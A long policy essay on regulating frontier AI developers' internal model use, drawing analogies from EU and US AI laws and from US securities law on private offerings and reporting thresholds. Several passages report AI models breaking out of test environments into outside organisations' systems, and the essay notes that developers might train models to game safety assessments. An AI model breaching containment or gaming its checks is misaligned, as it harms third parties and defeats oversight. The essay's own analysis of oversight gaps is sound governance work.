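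A developer outside Europe could also object that its internal use has nothing to do with the EU. Pistillo lists two provisions that could establish a connection. One covers organisations located in the EU that use AI systems, and the other covers systems whose output people use there. The second might reach a Californian company if code from its internal agents ends up in products that it sells in Europe, though that would require a very broad reading of "output".

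According to Kwon and Casper, even if internal models were covered, regulators would mainly see a developer's general safety framework and its incident reports, because the detailed report on each model is due only when the developer places it on the market. This is in some tension with Kwon and Casper's use of Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due as well.

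### The Commission's inquiry

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The fine matters more for internal models, because restricting market access doesn't affect a model that its developer never planned to sell.

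The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the office had sent requests covering security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, links the requests to the Hugging Face intrusion and to the Anthropic models that got into three organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient.

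Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. They also suggested getting around the research exemption by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

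The strength of the Commission's case probably depends on the model. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face activity is the hardest to bring under the Act, because OpenAI never planned to release it and was testing it at the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, is easier because a version was already on sale. If OpenAI offered it in the EU, the duties that apply throughout a model's lifecycle should cover it. The Commission might therefore win a case about these incidents without establishing that the Act covers a model nobody outside the company can use.

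### Three gaps and the cost of closing them

In an analysis published in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law, Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses of the other laws under three headings. The first is scope. The federal bill has no effective sanction for purely internal use, the EU law's coverage is open to dispute, and the state laws do not define "extensively".

The second gap they identify is that the laws assess models at fixed points while internal models keep changing. In their example, a company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be able to do much more, yet the company may have judged each change too small to report. The next quarterly summary should come after that, but it contains no underlying test data. The EU's Code tries to address this by requiring an update when a model gains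 tools or computing power that materially change what it can do, but the developer still decides which changes are material.

The third gap is that regulators lack information. A regulator usually establishes that a law covers a company and then demands documents. With internal models, establishing this often requires facts the regulator can't yet demand, such as a model's training compute and uses. Registration in New York will identify the large developers but not their models. Illinois's auditors will narrow this gap from 2028, but only for companies the state already knows about.

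Closing any of these gaps has drawbacks. To fix scope, Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on whether the company relies on a model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These are the right things to test, but regulators would have to trust the developer's answers. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it could cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Under either approach, a broad rule may burden ordinary research, while a generous research exemption would encourage developers to label all their work as research.

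For models that keep changing, a law could require a new assessment when a model shows a dangerous ability or takes on a new high-stakes task. Companies might then train their models to do well on the assessment. Continuous logs and regular inspections would be harder to game, but they cost more and need officials or auditors who can interpret the results.

Regulators could also demand the test data behind the summaries. Developers legitimately fear that trade secrets will leak, so the government would need secure facilities and expert staff. Kwon and Casper note that banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators already manage something similar. Kwon and Casper also consider stronger penalties, including fines scaled to revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly mislead regulators, and a bar on releasing products until the company's internal use complies. These penalties work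 only if someone detects the violation, so they regard whistleblower protection, which New York's Act lacks, as essential.

Extending existing safety duties to internal models seems likely to create new compliance burdens. Kwon and Casper argue that it need not, because developers already meet these duties for the products they sell, but some internal research relies on helpful-only models, and an internal model may change many times between releases. Applying the release rules unchanged would slow work that they have never covered, so anyone drafting a new law would have to decide which duties justify the delay.

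## Deciding which uses count as internal

A law that sets duties for internal use must first define whose use is internal. In securities law, the US Supreme Court rejected lawyers' assumption that a stock offering is private if it is made only to the company's own employees. A similar question arises for an AI developer's employees, even though they seem the safest group to include.

### Ralston Purina's "key employees"

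Ralston Purina made animal feed and cereals and had about 7,000 employees. Between 1947 and 1951 it sold some of them nearly $2 million of its stock without registering the sales. The company argued that the sales were private because it had offered the stock only to "key employees". The SEC sued, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Ralston Purina Co.* (1953).

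The company defined "key employee" broadly. At trial it said the term covered anyone who was eligible for promotion, who influenced colleagues, or who was ambitious and sympathetic to management. The buyers included an electrician, a stenographer, a veterinarian and a bakeshop foreman, and they lived in more than fifty communities across the country. More than 400 employees bought stock in each of 1949 and 1950. The company kept no record of the people to whom it had offered stock.

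Two lower courts sided with Ralston Purina, largely because it had chosen these employees for a sensible reason, which was to give its staff a stake in the business. The Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that the Securities Act exists to give investors the information they need to make a decision, so the exemption should depend on whether the people receiving the offer need that protection. An offering is private if it goes to people "shown to be able to fend for themselves". Nothing showed that these employees could get the kind of information that registration would have disclosed. Senior executives might qualify because their jobs give them that information, but other employees need the same protection as the rest of the investing public.

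The Court put the burden of proof on the company claiming the exemption. It also held that the company's motives, even if good, were irrelevant because the exemption depended on what the buyers knew.

The SEC had also asked for a rule that an offering to a substantial number of people could never be private. The Court refused to read a limit on numbers into the statute, since an offering can be public "whether to few or many". In a footnote, it quoted an English judge who thought that even one buyer might be "the public" if the seller meant him to be the first of a series. But the Court did allow the SEC to use a head count to decide which exemption claims to investigate.

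By the same reasoning, an employment contract would not make someone's use of an AI model internal. A researcher who ran the safety tests on an unreleased model knows how it fails, but a colleague in sales may know no more than a customer. The Court also worried that an employer could pressure its staff to buy, and staff whose managers expect them to work with an internal agent may find it just as hard to refuse.

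### From a standard to a safe harbour

The "able to fend for themselves" principle is sound, but a company can't easily use it to tell in advance whether its offering is legal. Regulation D, the SEC's main set of rules for exempt offerings, gives companies facts to check instead. For example, Rule 506(b) bans advertising and caps the number of unaccredited buyers at 35.

The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the text in force in June 2026 under the title *Exemption for limited offers and sales without regard to dollar amount*. The limit of 35 covers all the company's sales under the rule in any 90-day period. Each of these buyers must be able to evaluate the investment, either alone or with a representative's help. The company only needs to reasonably believe that it has met both conditions. It must give these buyers disclosure documents but does not have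 to give them to accredited investors.

Companies that want to advertise can use Rule 506(c) instead. Every buyer must then be accredited, and the company must take reasonable steps to verify this. It can look at tax forms or bank statements, for example, or get written confirmation from a broker, lawyer or accountant. Both versions of the rule exclude "bad actors". A company generally loses the exemption if one of its directors or executives has a recent conviction for securities fraud, unless it could not have found this out with reasonable care.

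These rules are cruder than the standard in Ralston Purina. They include the head count that the Court refused to impose, and they mostly use wealth as a proxy for knowledge. The SEC's *Accredited Investor Definition* (2020) describes the aim as identifying investors with enough knowledge and expertise, yet someone who inherits a fortune can qualify without either. Companies accept the rules because they are predictable. A company that sells to a thirty-sixth unaccredited buyer leaves the safe harbour and has to prove that its buyers could fend for themselves, but it has not necessarily made a public offering.

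An AI law could copy this structure. It could define internal use by a general standard, such as whether the users know the model's risks and can control the model, and guarantee internal status to any developer that meets specific conditions. Developers with unusual arrangements could still argue their case under the standard. Wealth would not be a useful condition, because a rich organisation may not know how to contain an AI agent. An exam like the one the SEC is considering for accredited investors would be more suitable, since it would test knowledge directly. The law might also adopt a version of the bad-actor rule, under which a developer that had concealed a leak would lose the guarantee for some years.

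### Splitting one offering into several

Any numerical limit gives companies a reason to split a large offering into smaller ones. A company with 70 unaccredited buyers could sell to 35 of them, declare the offering complete and sell to the rest a week later. The integration doctrine exists to prevent this, as LawCast's *When Can Separate Issuer Offerings That Occur Within a Short Time* explains. It lets the SEC and the courts treat several offerings as one and ask whether the combined offering qualifies for an exemption.

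From 1962 the SEC used a five-factor test, and one factor was whether the offerings were part of a single plan of financing. It replaced the test with the revised Rule 152, which it adopted in November 2020. The new rule took effect on 15 March 2021, according to Locke Lord's *Integration of Private and Public Offerings 2022* (2022).

The current text of the eCFR's *Integration* treats offerings as separate if the company can establish that each one is registered or exempt in its own right. If an exemption forbids advertising, the company must also reasonably believe that it did not find the buyers by advertising, or that it already had a substantive relationship with them. A company can skip this analysis if it fits one of several safe harbours. The main one applies when more than 30 calendar days separate the end of one offering from the start of the next. No safe harbour protects a company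 that complies with the wording of the rule as part of "a plan or scheme to evade" registration.

Suppose a company sells stock to 35 unaccredited buyers under Rule 506(b) and finishes on 5 January. On 10 February it starts a new offering and sells to 35 more. The gap is 36 days, so the offerings count as separate under Rule 152's 30-day safe harbour. The company has still broken the conditions of Rule 506(b), because it has sold to 70 such buyers within 90 days and the limit is 35. The limit therefore prevents a form of splitting that the safe harbour alone would allow.

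### Who is inside an AI developer

Definitions of internal deployment differ over who may have access. Pistillo quotes one from Meta that covers models available only to the company's own personnel. Another, by the researchers Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney, also allows access for a few outside experts. Under the reasoning in Ralston Purina, a person's contractual status matters less than what they know about the model and what they can do if it misbehaves.

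When a model's users are staff, the practical problem is proving that the use is internal. Ralston Purina could not say which employees it had approached, and an AI developer with thousands of staff could be in the same position. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose roughly how many employees have access to internal models, how senior they are and what tiers of access exist. A developer could use records of this information, and of the test results each group had seen, to show that its use was internal.

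Contractors often do the same work as employees, so a rule should treat both groups alike if they get the same information and work under the same controls. But the contracting firm's systems may be less secure than the developer's. The outsiders who gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April got in through a vendor. A contractor working on the developer's machines is therefore easier to count as internal than one who connects from elsewhere.

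Common ownership is weak evidence that an affiliate should count as an insider. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's plan for Grok to read every post and watch every video, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content. If one company in a group builds a model and a sister company runs it on a social network, the sister company's engineers may never have seen the model's test results. They should count as outsiders until they have, and the network's users are outsiders in any case.

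A cloud host may store and run a model without using it for anything. *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (AWS, 2026) describes how AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered the model from one US region to organisations on an approved list. AWS was also among the first partners to use the model to defend its own software. As a host, it resembled the transfer agent that keeps a company's share register and needed to show only that it could keep the model secure, but to use the model as a partner it had to qualify like any other user. A rule that classified companies instead of roles would therefore misclassify AWS in one of its two roles.

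Outside evaluators pass the information test easily, because they produce much of the information. State laws already exclude access for evaluation from their definitions of deployment. But an expert user can still let a model reach people who know nothing about it. Several of the 2026 break-ins began in a test environment that the evaluator Irregular had supplied.

### When a limited release becomes a public one

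Mythos Preview is a difficult case because Anthropic gave it to outsiders but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners in April 2026. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling commercially.

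At that point the release looked much like a private placement with institutions. Companies such as Apple and Cisco can judge the risks of running a hacking model on their own code, and they had a great deal of information about this one. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start on attackers, but on the Court's reasoning this good motive would not help it. Anthropic would have to rely on what its partners knew.

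On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also announced plans to expand further and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools.

The 30-day period in Rule 152 starts only when the first offering ends, and an offering ends when the company stops looking for buyers. Anthropic kept the programme open and said it would grow. By analogy, this was one release that expanded from about 50 organisations to about 200, so a similar rule for AI models would not separate the two announcements, even though they were about eight weeks apart.

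A single release to 200 organisations need not be public, because a company can sell securities to any number of accredited investors and stay within the exemption. The developer's burden of proof does get heavier as the release grows. Anthropic could probably show that each of its first 50 partners understood the model, but showing this for 100,000 organisations would be much harder, and any one of them might have thousands of employees with access. A limited release has arguably become public once the developer can no longer show that the people using the model understand its risks and can control it. Regulators could still use a head count to decide when to ask for that proof, as the Court allowed for securities offerings.

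Anthropic's later releases are harder to classify. After Mythos Preview, it released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, each to vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can now apply through verification programmes, and the company publishes its prices. This resembles Rule 506(c) more than Rule 506(b), since Anthropic advertises openly but checks who gets in. Publicity alone should not make such a release count as public. The checks would have to be real, though, and could follow Rule 506(c) by asking for documents or a professional's confirmation instead of a ticked box.

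If the count restarted with each version, a developer could keep a model in limited release indefinitely by renaming it. The 90-day cap in Rule 506(b) avoids this problem by counting everyone who buys from the company under the rule, across all its offerings. An AI rule could likewise count all the organisations with access to any of a developer's restricted models. It should probably count only current access, because a developer can close an account, whereas a company can't take back a share it has sold. Access to Mythos 5, for example, stopped altogether for a time after the US government issued an export control directive.

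Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic offers more broadly with safeguards that block or limit risky work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 would therefore count as public under a law that classified models by their weights, but as limited under one that classified them by their configuration. Configuration is the better guide, because Mythos 5.2 lets the vetted organisations do things that Fable 5.2 blocks.

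Developers may stage access for safety reasons rather than to evade rules. In June Anthropic said that it wanted to make Mythos-level abilities generally available but did not yet have strong enough safeguards. A rule against schemes to evade should target developers that have no safety reason for staging access and keep adding groups of customers to avoid the duties of a general release.

Borrowing the private placement exemption for limited releases could remove the transparency report that California's law probably already requires for a release like Project Glasswing. Anthropic published a long model card for Mythos Preview, but another developer might publish nothing. Anyone drafting a separate category for limited releases would do well to keep the report.

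### Buyers and bystanders

All these comparisons depend on whether the people who use a model can protect themselves. That is the right question for shares, because information helps a buyer decide whether to risk her money. But people harmed by an internal model have usually had no chance to decide whether to take the risk.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows how badly the securities test could go wrong if applied directly to AI models. The few OpenAI staff who had used the research prototype were as able to fend for themselves as any users could be, so a test based on Ralston Purina would have classed this as a very private use, even though the harm fell on another company. The test may even favour the more dangerous uses, because an expert can do more damage with a hacking model than a beginner can. A limited release has the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic estimates that, for most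 Glasswing partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people, hardly any of whom had a say in the programme.

On this view, the drafter should look to fields where the danger falls on third parties. Kwon and Casper point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors on site at nuclear facilities, with real-time access to monitoring data. The operators' expertise does not exempt a plant from inspection. Drug companies must send detailed trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before they begin testing.

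A defender of the comparison could reply that the Court's method still works if applied to different people. The Court wrote that the exemption should depend on whether "the particular class of persons affected" needs protection. In a sale of stock, those people are the buyers. With an AI model, they include anyone whose systems, data or safety the model could affect. The developer would then have to show that those people have adequate information and protection.

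| Use of a model | Who is exposed | What they know about the model | What protects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical coding agent with no internet access | Mainly the developer | Its test results and logs | Isolation, and staff who review its code |
| OpenAI's prototype in hacking tests | Any organisation it could reach online | Nothing | Limits on internet access, which failed |
| Mythos Preview at a Glasswing partner | The partner and everyone who relies on its software | A public model card, but not the flaws that remain secret | Vetting of partners, and fixes once users install them |

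This version classifies both cases better. The coding agent would qualify as internal if it is truly isolated and its code does not go straight into products. OpenAI's hacking tests would not have qualified if the company had been honest about the warning signs its staff had already seen. OpenAI would have had the burden of proof, and good intentions and a small number of users would not have met it.

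Information is much less useful to bystanders than to investors, so rules for bystanders have to rely mostly on direct protection rather than disclosure. Hugging Face might have strengthened its defences if it had known about the prototype, but most people could do nothing with a 244-page model card. Some disclosures would make bystanders less safe. Charnock and colleagues warn that details of specific safeguards could expose those safeguards' weaknesses. Publishing a software flaw before a fix exists helps attackers, and Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them.

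The group of people at risk also has no clear limit. A thief who stole the weights of a powerful hacking model could threaten almost anyone who uses a computer. If the developer had to inform and protect all of them, no such model could count as internal, and the category would be useless.

Rule 506(b) offers a partial solution by letting a buyer who can't evaluate an investment alone qualify with a representative who can. A regulator or an independent evaluator could represent bystanders in a similar way, by reading test results that bystanders will never see and judging whether the safeguards are good enough. But bystanders can't choose or dismiss their representative, so the law would have to ensure that the representative is independent of the developer.

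It therefore seems better to separate two decisions that securities law can combine: whether access is internal, limited or public, and which duties apply. The first can depend on what users know and control, but the second should depend on the danger to bystanders, even when access is entirely internal. An isolated coding agent and a hacking prototype might both count as internal, but only the prototype would need someone independent to check its containment before testing began.

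## Setting the size at which public duties begin

A duty that starts when a model is released may start too late for an internal model, or never. Securities law once had a similar gap. Some companies had many shareholders and busy trading in their stock but no duty to report to the public, because their shares were not listed on an exchange. In 1964 Congress added Section 12(g) to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. That section requires a company to report once it reaches a certain size, even if it has never made a public offering.

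### When a private company must report

According to Sjostrom's *Questioning the 500 Equity Holders Trigger*, Congress wanted people who bought shares through brokers, off the exchanges, to have the same protection as buyers of listed shares. It used shareholder numbers and company assets as proxies for trading, and required a company to register its shares if it had 500 holders and more than $1 million in assets.

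A company that registers under Section 12(g) files a Form 10, which contains audited accounts and describes its business, property, legal disputes, executive pay and dealings with its managers. It then files annual and quarterly reports, plus current reports when something important happens. It takes on nearly all the duties of a listed company, but registration does not raise capital or create a ready market for its shares.

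The JOBS Act of 2012, a law meant to help young companies raise money, loosened the test. According to the SEC's *Changes to Exchange Act Registration Requirements*, a company must now register if it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 holders or 500 holders who are not accredited investors. The company checks the numbers on the last day of its financial year and has 120 days to register if it is over the limit. The asset figure made no practical difference because the SEC had already raised it to $10 million by rule. The new holder limits mattered much more, as did a new exclusion for people who received their shares through an employee compensation plan.

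That exclusion is hard to reconcile with Ralston Purina, where the Supreme Court held that ordinary employees need the same protection as other investors. A company can now have 10,000 employee shareholders without counting any of them toward the threshold. Employees do have some separate protection. In the early 2000s, a company that issued more than $5 million of stock options in 12 months had to register them or give the recipients detailed financial information. Google kept its own count of the options it issued. In a case that Google settled, the SEC found that the company had issued over $80 million worth to its staff between 2002 and 2004 and had done neither.

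Most companies can stop reporting only when they have fewer than 300 holders, far below the number at which they had to start. This gap keeps a company near the starting threshold from starting and stopping its reports from year to year.

### How 500 investors become one holder

The test counts holders "of record", which roughly means the names on the company's own list of shareholders. A corporation, partnership or trust on that list normally counts as one holder, however many people have money in it, under the eCFR's *Definition of securities "held of record"*. Joint owners also count as one. If a broker holds shares in its own name for its customers, only the broker counts, according to PwC's *How is the number of record holders determined under Rule 12g5-1?*

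Suppose a software company has $50 million in assets and 1,900 holders of record, all of them accredited. Another 500 accredited investors want to buy in. If they buy directly, the company ends the year with 2,400 holders and has to register. If they invest through a fund that buys the shares, the company has 1,901 holders and can stay private, even though the same 2,400 investors have money at stake.

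The rule is meant to stop companies from exploiting this. If a company "knows or has reason to know" that the main purpose of an arrangement is to get around Section 12(g), it must count the people behind the arrangement. The software company's count would then return to 2,400. But a fund can have other purposes, such as negotiating better terms or saving its members paperwork, and the SEC would have to show that these were secondary.

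While an SEC commissioner, Allison Herren Lee suggested changing the definition of "held of record" because she was worried about how fast private markets were growing. As of August 2026, the definition still mostly counts the names on a company's list of shareholders. The SEC's power to count the people behind those names is also open to dispute because, as *Legal Guardrails for a Unicorn Crackdown* points out, Congress did not explicitly grant it in 2012.

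### Google and Facebook reach the limit

Google ended 2003 with more than 500 shareholders and far more than $10 million in assets, so it had to register by 29 April 2004. That day it filed both its Form 10 and the registration statement for its public offering. The founders' letter in Google's *Form S-1* says the deadline "accelerated our decision" to go public. Google had been in no hurry because it was generating its own cash and its investors were patient.

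Facebook (2011) announced in January that it had raised $1.5 billion, including $1 billion through a single Goldman Sachs fund for clients outside the United States. A fund like that can bring in many investors while adding only one name to the company's list of shareholders. But it did not keep Facebook under the 500-shareholder limit. The company said it had expected to pass 500 shareholders in 2011 even without the deal, and that it would start publishing financial reports by 30 April 2012. It went public in May 2012.

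Section 12(g) therefore brought forward disclosures that both companies might otherwise have put off for years. Sjostrom thought in 2011 that this was a mistake. Google's shares had no trading market before the company listed, so the number of holders was a poor proxy for trading, which was what Congress cared about. The rule was harder on smaller companies, because no bank was waiting to take them public, and they might stop raising money to avoid a 500th shareholder. He proposed exempting any company whose shares changed hands no more than ten times a month on average. A company could stay within that limit by requiring shareholders to get its approval for every transfer.

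Sjostrom's test is closer to the law's purpose, but it lets the company decide whether the duty begins. AI laws whose duties begin when a model is released already give developers that choice.

### Did looser limits keep companies private?

Private companies can now raise sums that once required a stock exchange. Facebook's $1.5 billion was far less than the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by the time it filed to go public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

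*Legal Guardrails for a Unicorn Crackdown* lists the 2012 law as one of several causes of this growth. The timing suggests that the law did not start it. The number of listed American companies had been falling since the late 1990s, and Sjostrom described the disappearance of small public offerings a year before Congress raised the limit. Google's founders gave other reasons for waiting to go public, including the heavier requirements on public companies that followed the corporate scandals of the early 2000s.

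Still, the founders' letter is good evidence that the holder limit affected when Google went public. A limit of 2,000 holders might well have let it wait longer. Looser rules most plausibly gave more time to companies that already had the money and the desire to stay private.

### Would release duties keep models inside?

If public duties begin at release, a developer can postpone them by keeping a model internal, as a company could once postpone reporting by staying under 500 shareholders. Kwon and Casper warn that the most capable systems may remain internal, where oversight is weakest. They present this as an argument about incentives, not a finding.

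Developers have reasons to delay releasing a model. OpenAI's Codex lead, for example, saw a competitive advantage in GPT-6 Astra before its release. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A developer that gains this much from using a model internally gives up less by delaying its sale.

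But delaying a release is still expensive. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 by giving customers access to its models. Both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing new models after California's law took effect in January 2026. A transparency report costs very little compared with a quarter's revenue, so the present duties probably change few release dates.

The developers of the models that did stay internal, or nearly so, gave reasons other than avoiding a legal duty. OpenAI called its model a research prototype, and Anthropic cited a lack of safeguards for Mythos-level abilities. But neither company would be likely to announce that it was avoiding a legal duty, so their explanations are limited evidence of their motives.

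Stricter requirements for release would give developers more reason to delay or avoid it. If a law required six months of outside testing before release, a developer might reasonably decide to use the model internally for those six months, or not to release it at all. A law that makes release more demanding should therefore also set a threshold that applies whether or not the developer releases anything.

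### Six things a law could measure

A numerical threshold would at least be clearer than the undefined word "extensively" in the state laws. The difficulty is choosing what to count.

| Measure | What it captures | How a developer could evade it | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (10²⁶ operations) | Large training runs, whether or not a release follows | Stay just under the line, or leave some of the computing out of the total | An auditor with training logs; a cloud host in part |
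| Revenue | Commercial size and ability to pay for compliance | Keep the best models inside, or book sales through an affiliate | Financial auditors and tax authorities |
| Research spending | The effort to build frontier models, before any sale | Split the spending between companies, or label it as product costs | Financial auditors, with technical help |
| Share of computing used internally | How far the developer relies on its own models | Run staff work through customer accounts | An auditor with usage logs |
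| Number and autonomy of agents | How much work models do with little supervision | Count a group of agents as one, or add token human approvals | An auditor with agent logs |
| Access to critical systems | The damage a model could do | Call a system non-critical, or ignore indirect routes to it | Security testers working inside the company |

**Training compute** is the measure in California's and New York's laws. Its main advantage is that it can apply before release. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, that no research identifies the threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the point where models become dangerous. Supporters of an earlier California bill chose that number to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

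Training compute soon became a less reliable proxy for capability. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, improved its answers by using more computing power to answer each question, and that computing power is not included in a threshold based on training compute. A smaller version, o1-mini, was better at coding than many frontier models and almost certainly fell below the threshold.

The total is also hard to calculate. Suppose one model generates data using 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ to train another model on that data. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ if generating the data counts and 9 × 10²⁵ if it doesn't, so whether the law applies depends on the accounting rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same problem with failed training runs that restart from a checkpoint. They also describe a case that matters a great deal for internal use, in which a covered model discovers a more efficient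 design and the developer trains a successor below the threshold.

**Revenue** is easy to check, but it is the measure least related to a developer's internal models. A company with rich backers could spend billions on a model for its own research and sell nothing. It would then not have to file the quarterly summaries of internal risk that California and New York require only from developers above the revenue limit. A threshold based on **research spending** would cover that company, but research spending is somewhat harder to audit, because someone has to decide whether an engineer who improves both a product and the next model is doing research.

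**The share of computing used internally** can mislead as a measure of internal deployment, and the absolute amount is a better guide. A developer that devotes 60% of its 10,000 chips to its own work uses 6,000 chips. A rival that devotes 10% of 200,000 uses 20,000, yet its percentage would make it look far less dependent on internal models. Cloud companies could confirm how much computing a developer rents, though usually not what it is for. That check will weaken if developers build their own facilities, as Anthropic plans to do according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

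**The number of agents** has the same weakness as the number of holders of record. An agent can direct other agents, so a rule that counted only the agents started by staff would treat one coordinator and its 500 helpers as a single agent. A drafter could borrow the anti-evasion rule and count the helpers whenever the developer has reason to know that the structure is mainly meant to lower the total. Autonomy is even harder to measure. A thousand agents that stop for approval before each step may be safer than one that works alone for a week, but approval adds no safety if the employee giving it doesn't read the requests.

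**Access to critical systems** comes closest to measuring the danger to bystanders. But a model's official permissions may not match what it can reach, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. A threshold would have to cover any system the model could plausibly reach, and only someone who has tested the barriers can judge which systems those are.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to basing the threshold on direct measurements of dangerous abilities, although that may look simpler than any of these options. They argue that if a bad test result brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to run the test.

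Section 12(g) checks the number of holders on one day a year, which is tolerable because shareholders are hard to remove overnight. A developer, however, could pause most of its agents on 31 December and restart them the next morning, so a rule for AI should use an average or a peak over the whole year. Section 12(g)'s lower limit for leaving coverage is worth copying, because without it a developer could move in and out of coverage between training runs.

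### Regulating the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should cover companies rather than particular models. Their sample wording uses an illustrative threshold, covering a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology. A high spending threshold would also exempt start-ups.

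Regulators can approve each drug separately because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the whole bank because a failure inside it can make a safe product risky overnight. An internal AI model is more like a bank's product than a drug, since its risk depends on who can use it, which tools it has and how well the company monitors it.

Some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government could steal a valuable training method from a careless developer, or an employee could sabotage the systems that monitor for misuse. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models, a highly capable agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology and a much weaker model that does. Each might pass its own assessment even though the two together pose a serious threat.

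Supervising the company would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. The developer would report regularly on dangerous abilities in any model it was training, storing or using. Between reports, it would disclose major decisions, such as a change likely to make its systems much more capable. This schedule suits internal models, which may never have a release date.

This approach would have covered OpenAI before the Hugging Face prototype existed. It also helps regulators know whom to question, because financial records can show that a company is spending billions on AI research even when nobody outside knows what it has built.

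A company could try to stay below a $1 billion spending threshold by splitting itself into affiliates. If three affiliates each spend $400 million, none reaches the threshold, although the group spends $1.2 billion. Banking and labour law already deal with this by adding together companies under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such splitting would be easy to spot in AI because so few companies work at the frontier.

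Proponents of spending thresholds admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that such thresholds miss small developers. If dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, a company spending far less than $1 billion could build a harmful model. Proponents argue that the largest developers would still need special supervision because new dangers are likely to appear there first.

The state laws already combine the two approaches by using both a model's training compute and its developer's revenue. A modest amendment could count a developer as "large" if either its revenue or its research spending were high enough, which would cover companies that spend heavily on research but sell nothing. Spending could then determine which companies must report, but access to critical systems would be a better basis for the heavier duties, because company size is a poor guide to which internal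 uses are dangerous.

### What a stock market listing reveals

Securities law could also bring large AI companies into its own reporting system. Moini's *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars* proposes adding triggers to Section 12(g), such as a company's valuation, revenue or number of employees. Under the present test, a company worth $500 billion with 200 institutional shareholders need not register. Under Moini's proposal, it would have to publish the same annual and quarterly reports as a listed company, but would not have to list.

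Moini says a revenue trigger would need no new statute, which seems doubtful. The SEC raised the asset limit under its power to exempt companies, but a revenue trigger would impose duties on companies that Congress left out. Moini is more convincing in saying that the idea is not a safety regime and that securities law would be the wrong tool for one.

Anthropic's public offering is a test of how much a listing reveals. The company sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement on 1 June 2026, so the regulator could review it for almost five months before investors saw the public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October. The shares began trading in November.

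The filing disclosed much about Anthropic's finances and control. Mowshowitz reports that the company had $131 billion on hand and that its founders will largely run it through a special class of share. Accounts of its computing plans vary, probably because they count different things. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, while Mowshowitz puts total commitments at roughly $800 billion. These figures would help a regulator apply a spending threshold, but they don't identify any model or show what it can access.

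Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section of Anthropic's filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. It includes the risk that the company's own technology could endanger humanity. But Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that it treats rogue agents and other harms as possible costs to Anthropic and leaves out the harm they could do to everyone else.

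That follows from the law's purpose. Jia's *The LLM Public Offering* explains that a company must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and that the SEC's requirements do not specifically address modern AI risks. An internal model that could break into a small company's systems might matter a great deal to that company but hardly affect Anthropic's share price.

Google shows how wide this gap can be. Its parent company was already listed when a Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May 2026, but the public learned of it only in September, from a newspaper.

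A stock market listing may even make a developer more guarded in what it says about AI risks. Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about these risks "may be used against us in litigation", which gives its lawyers a reason to edit future statements.

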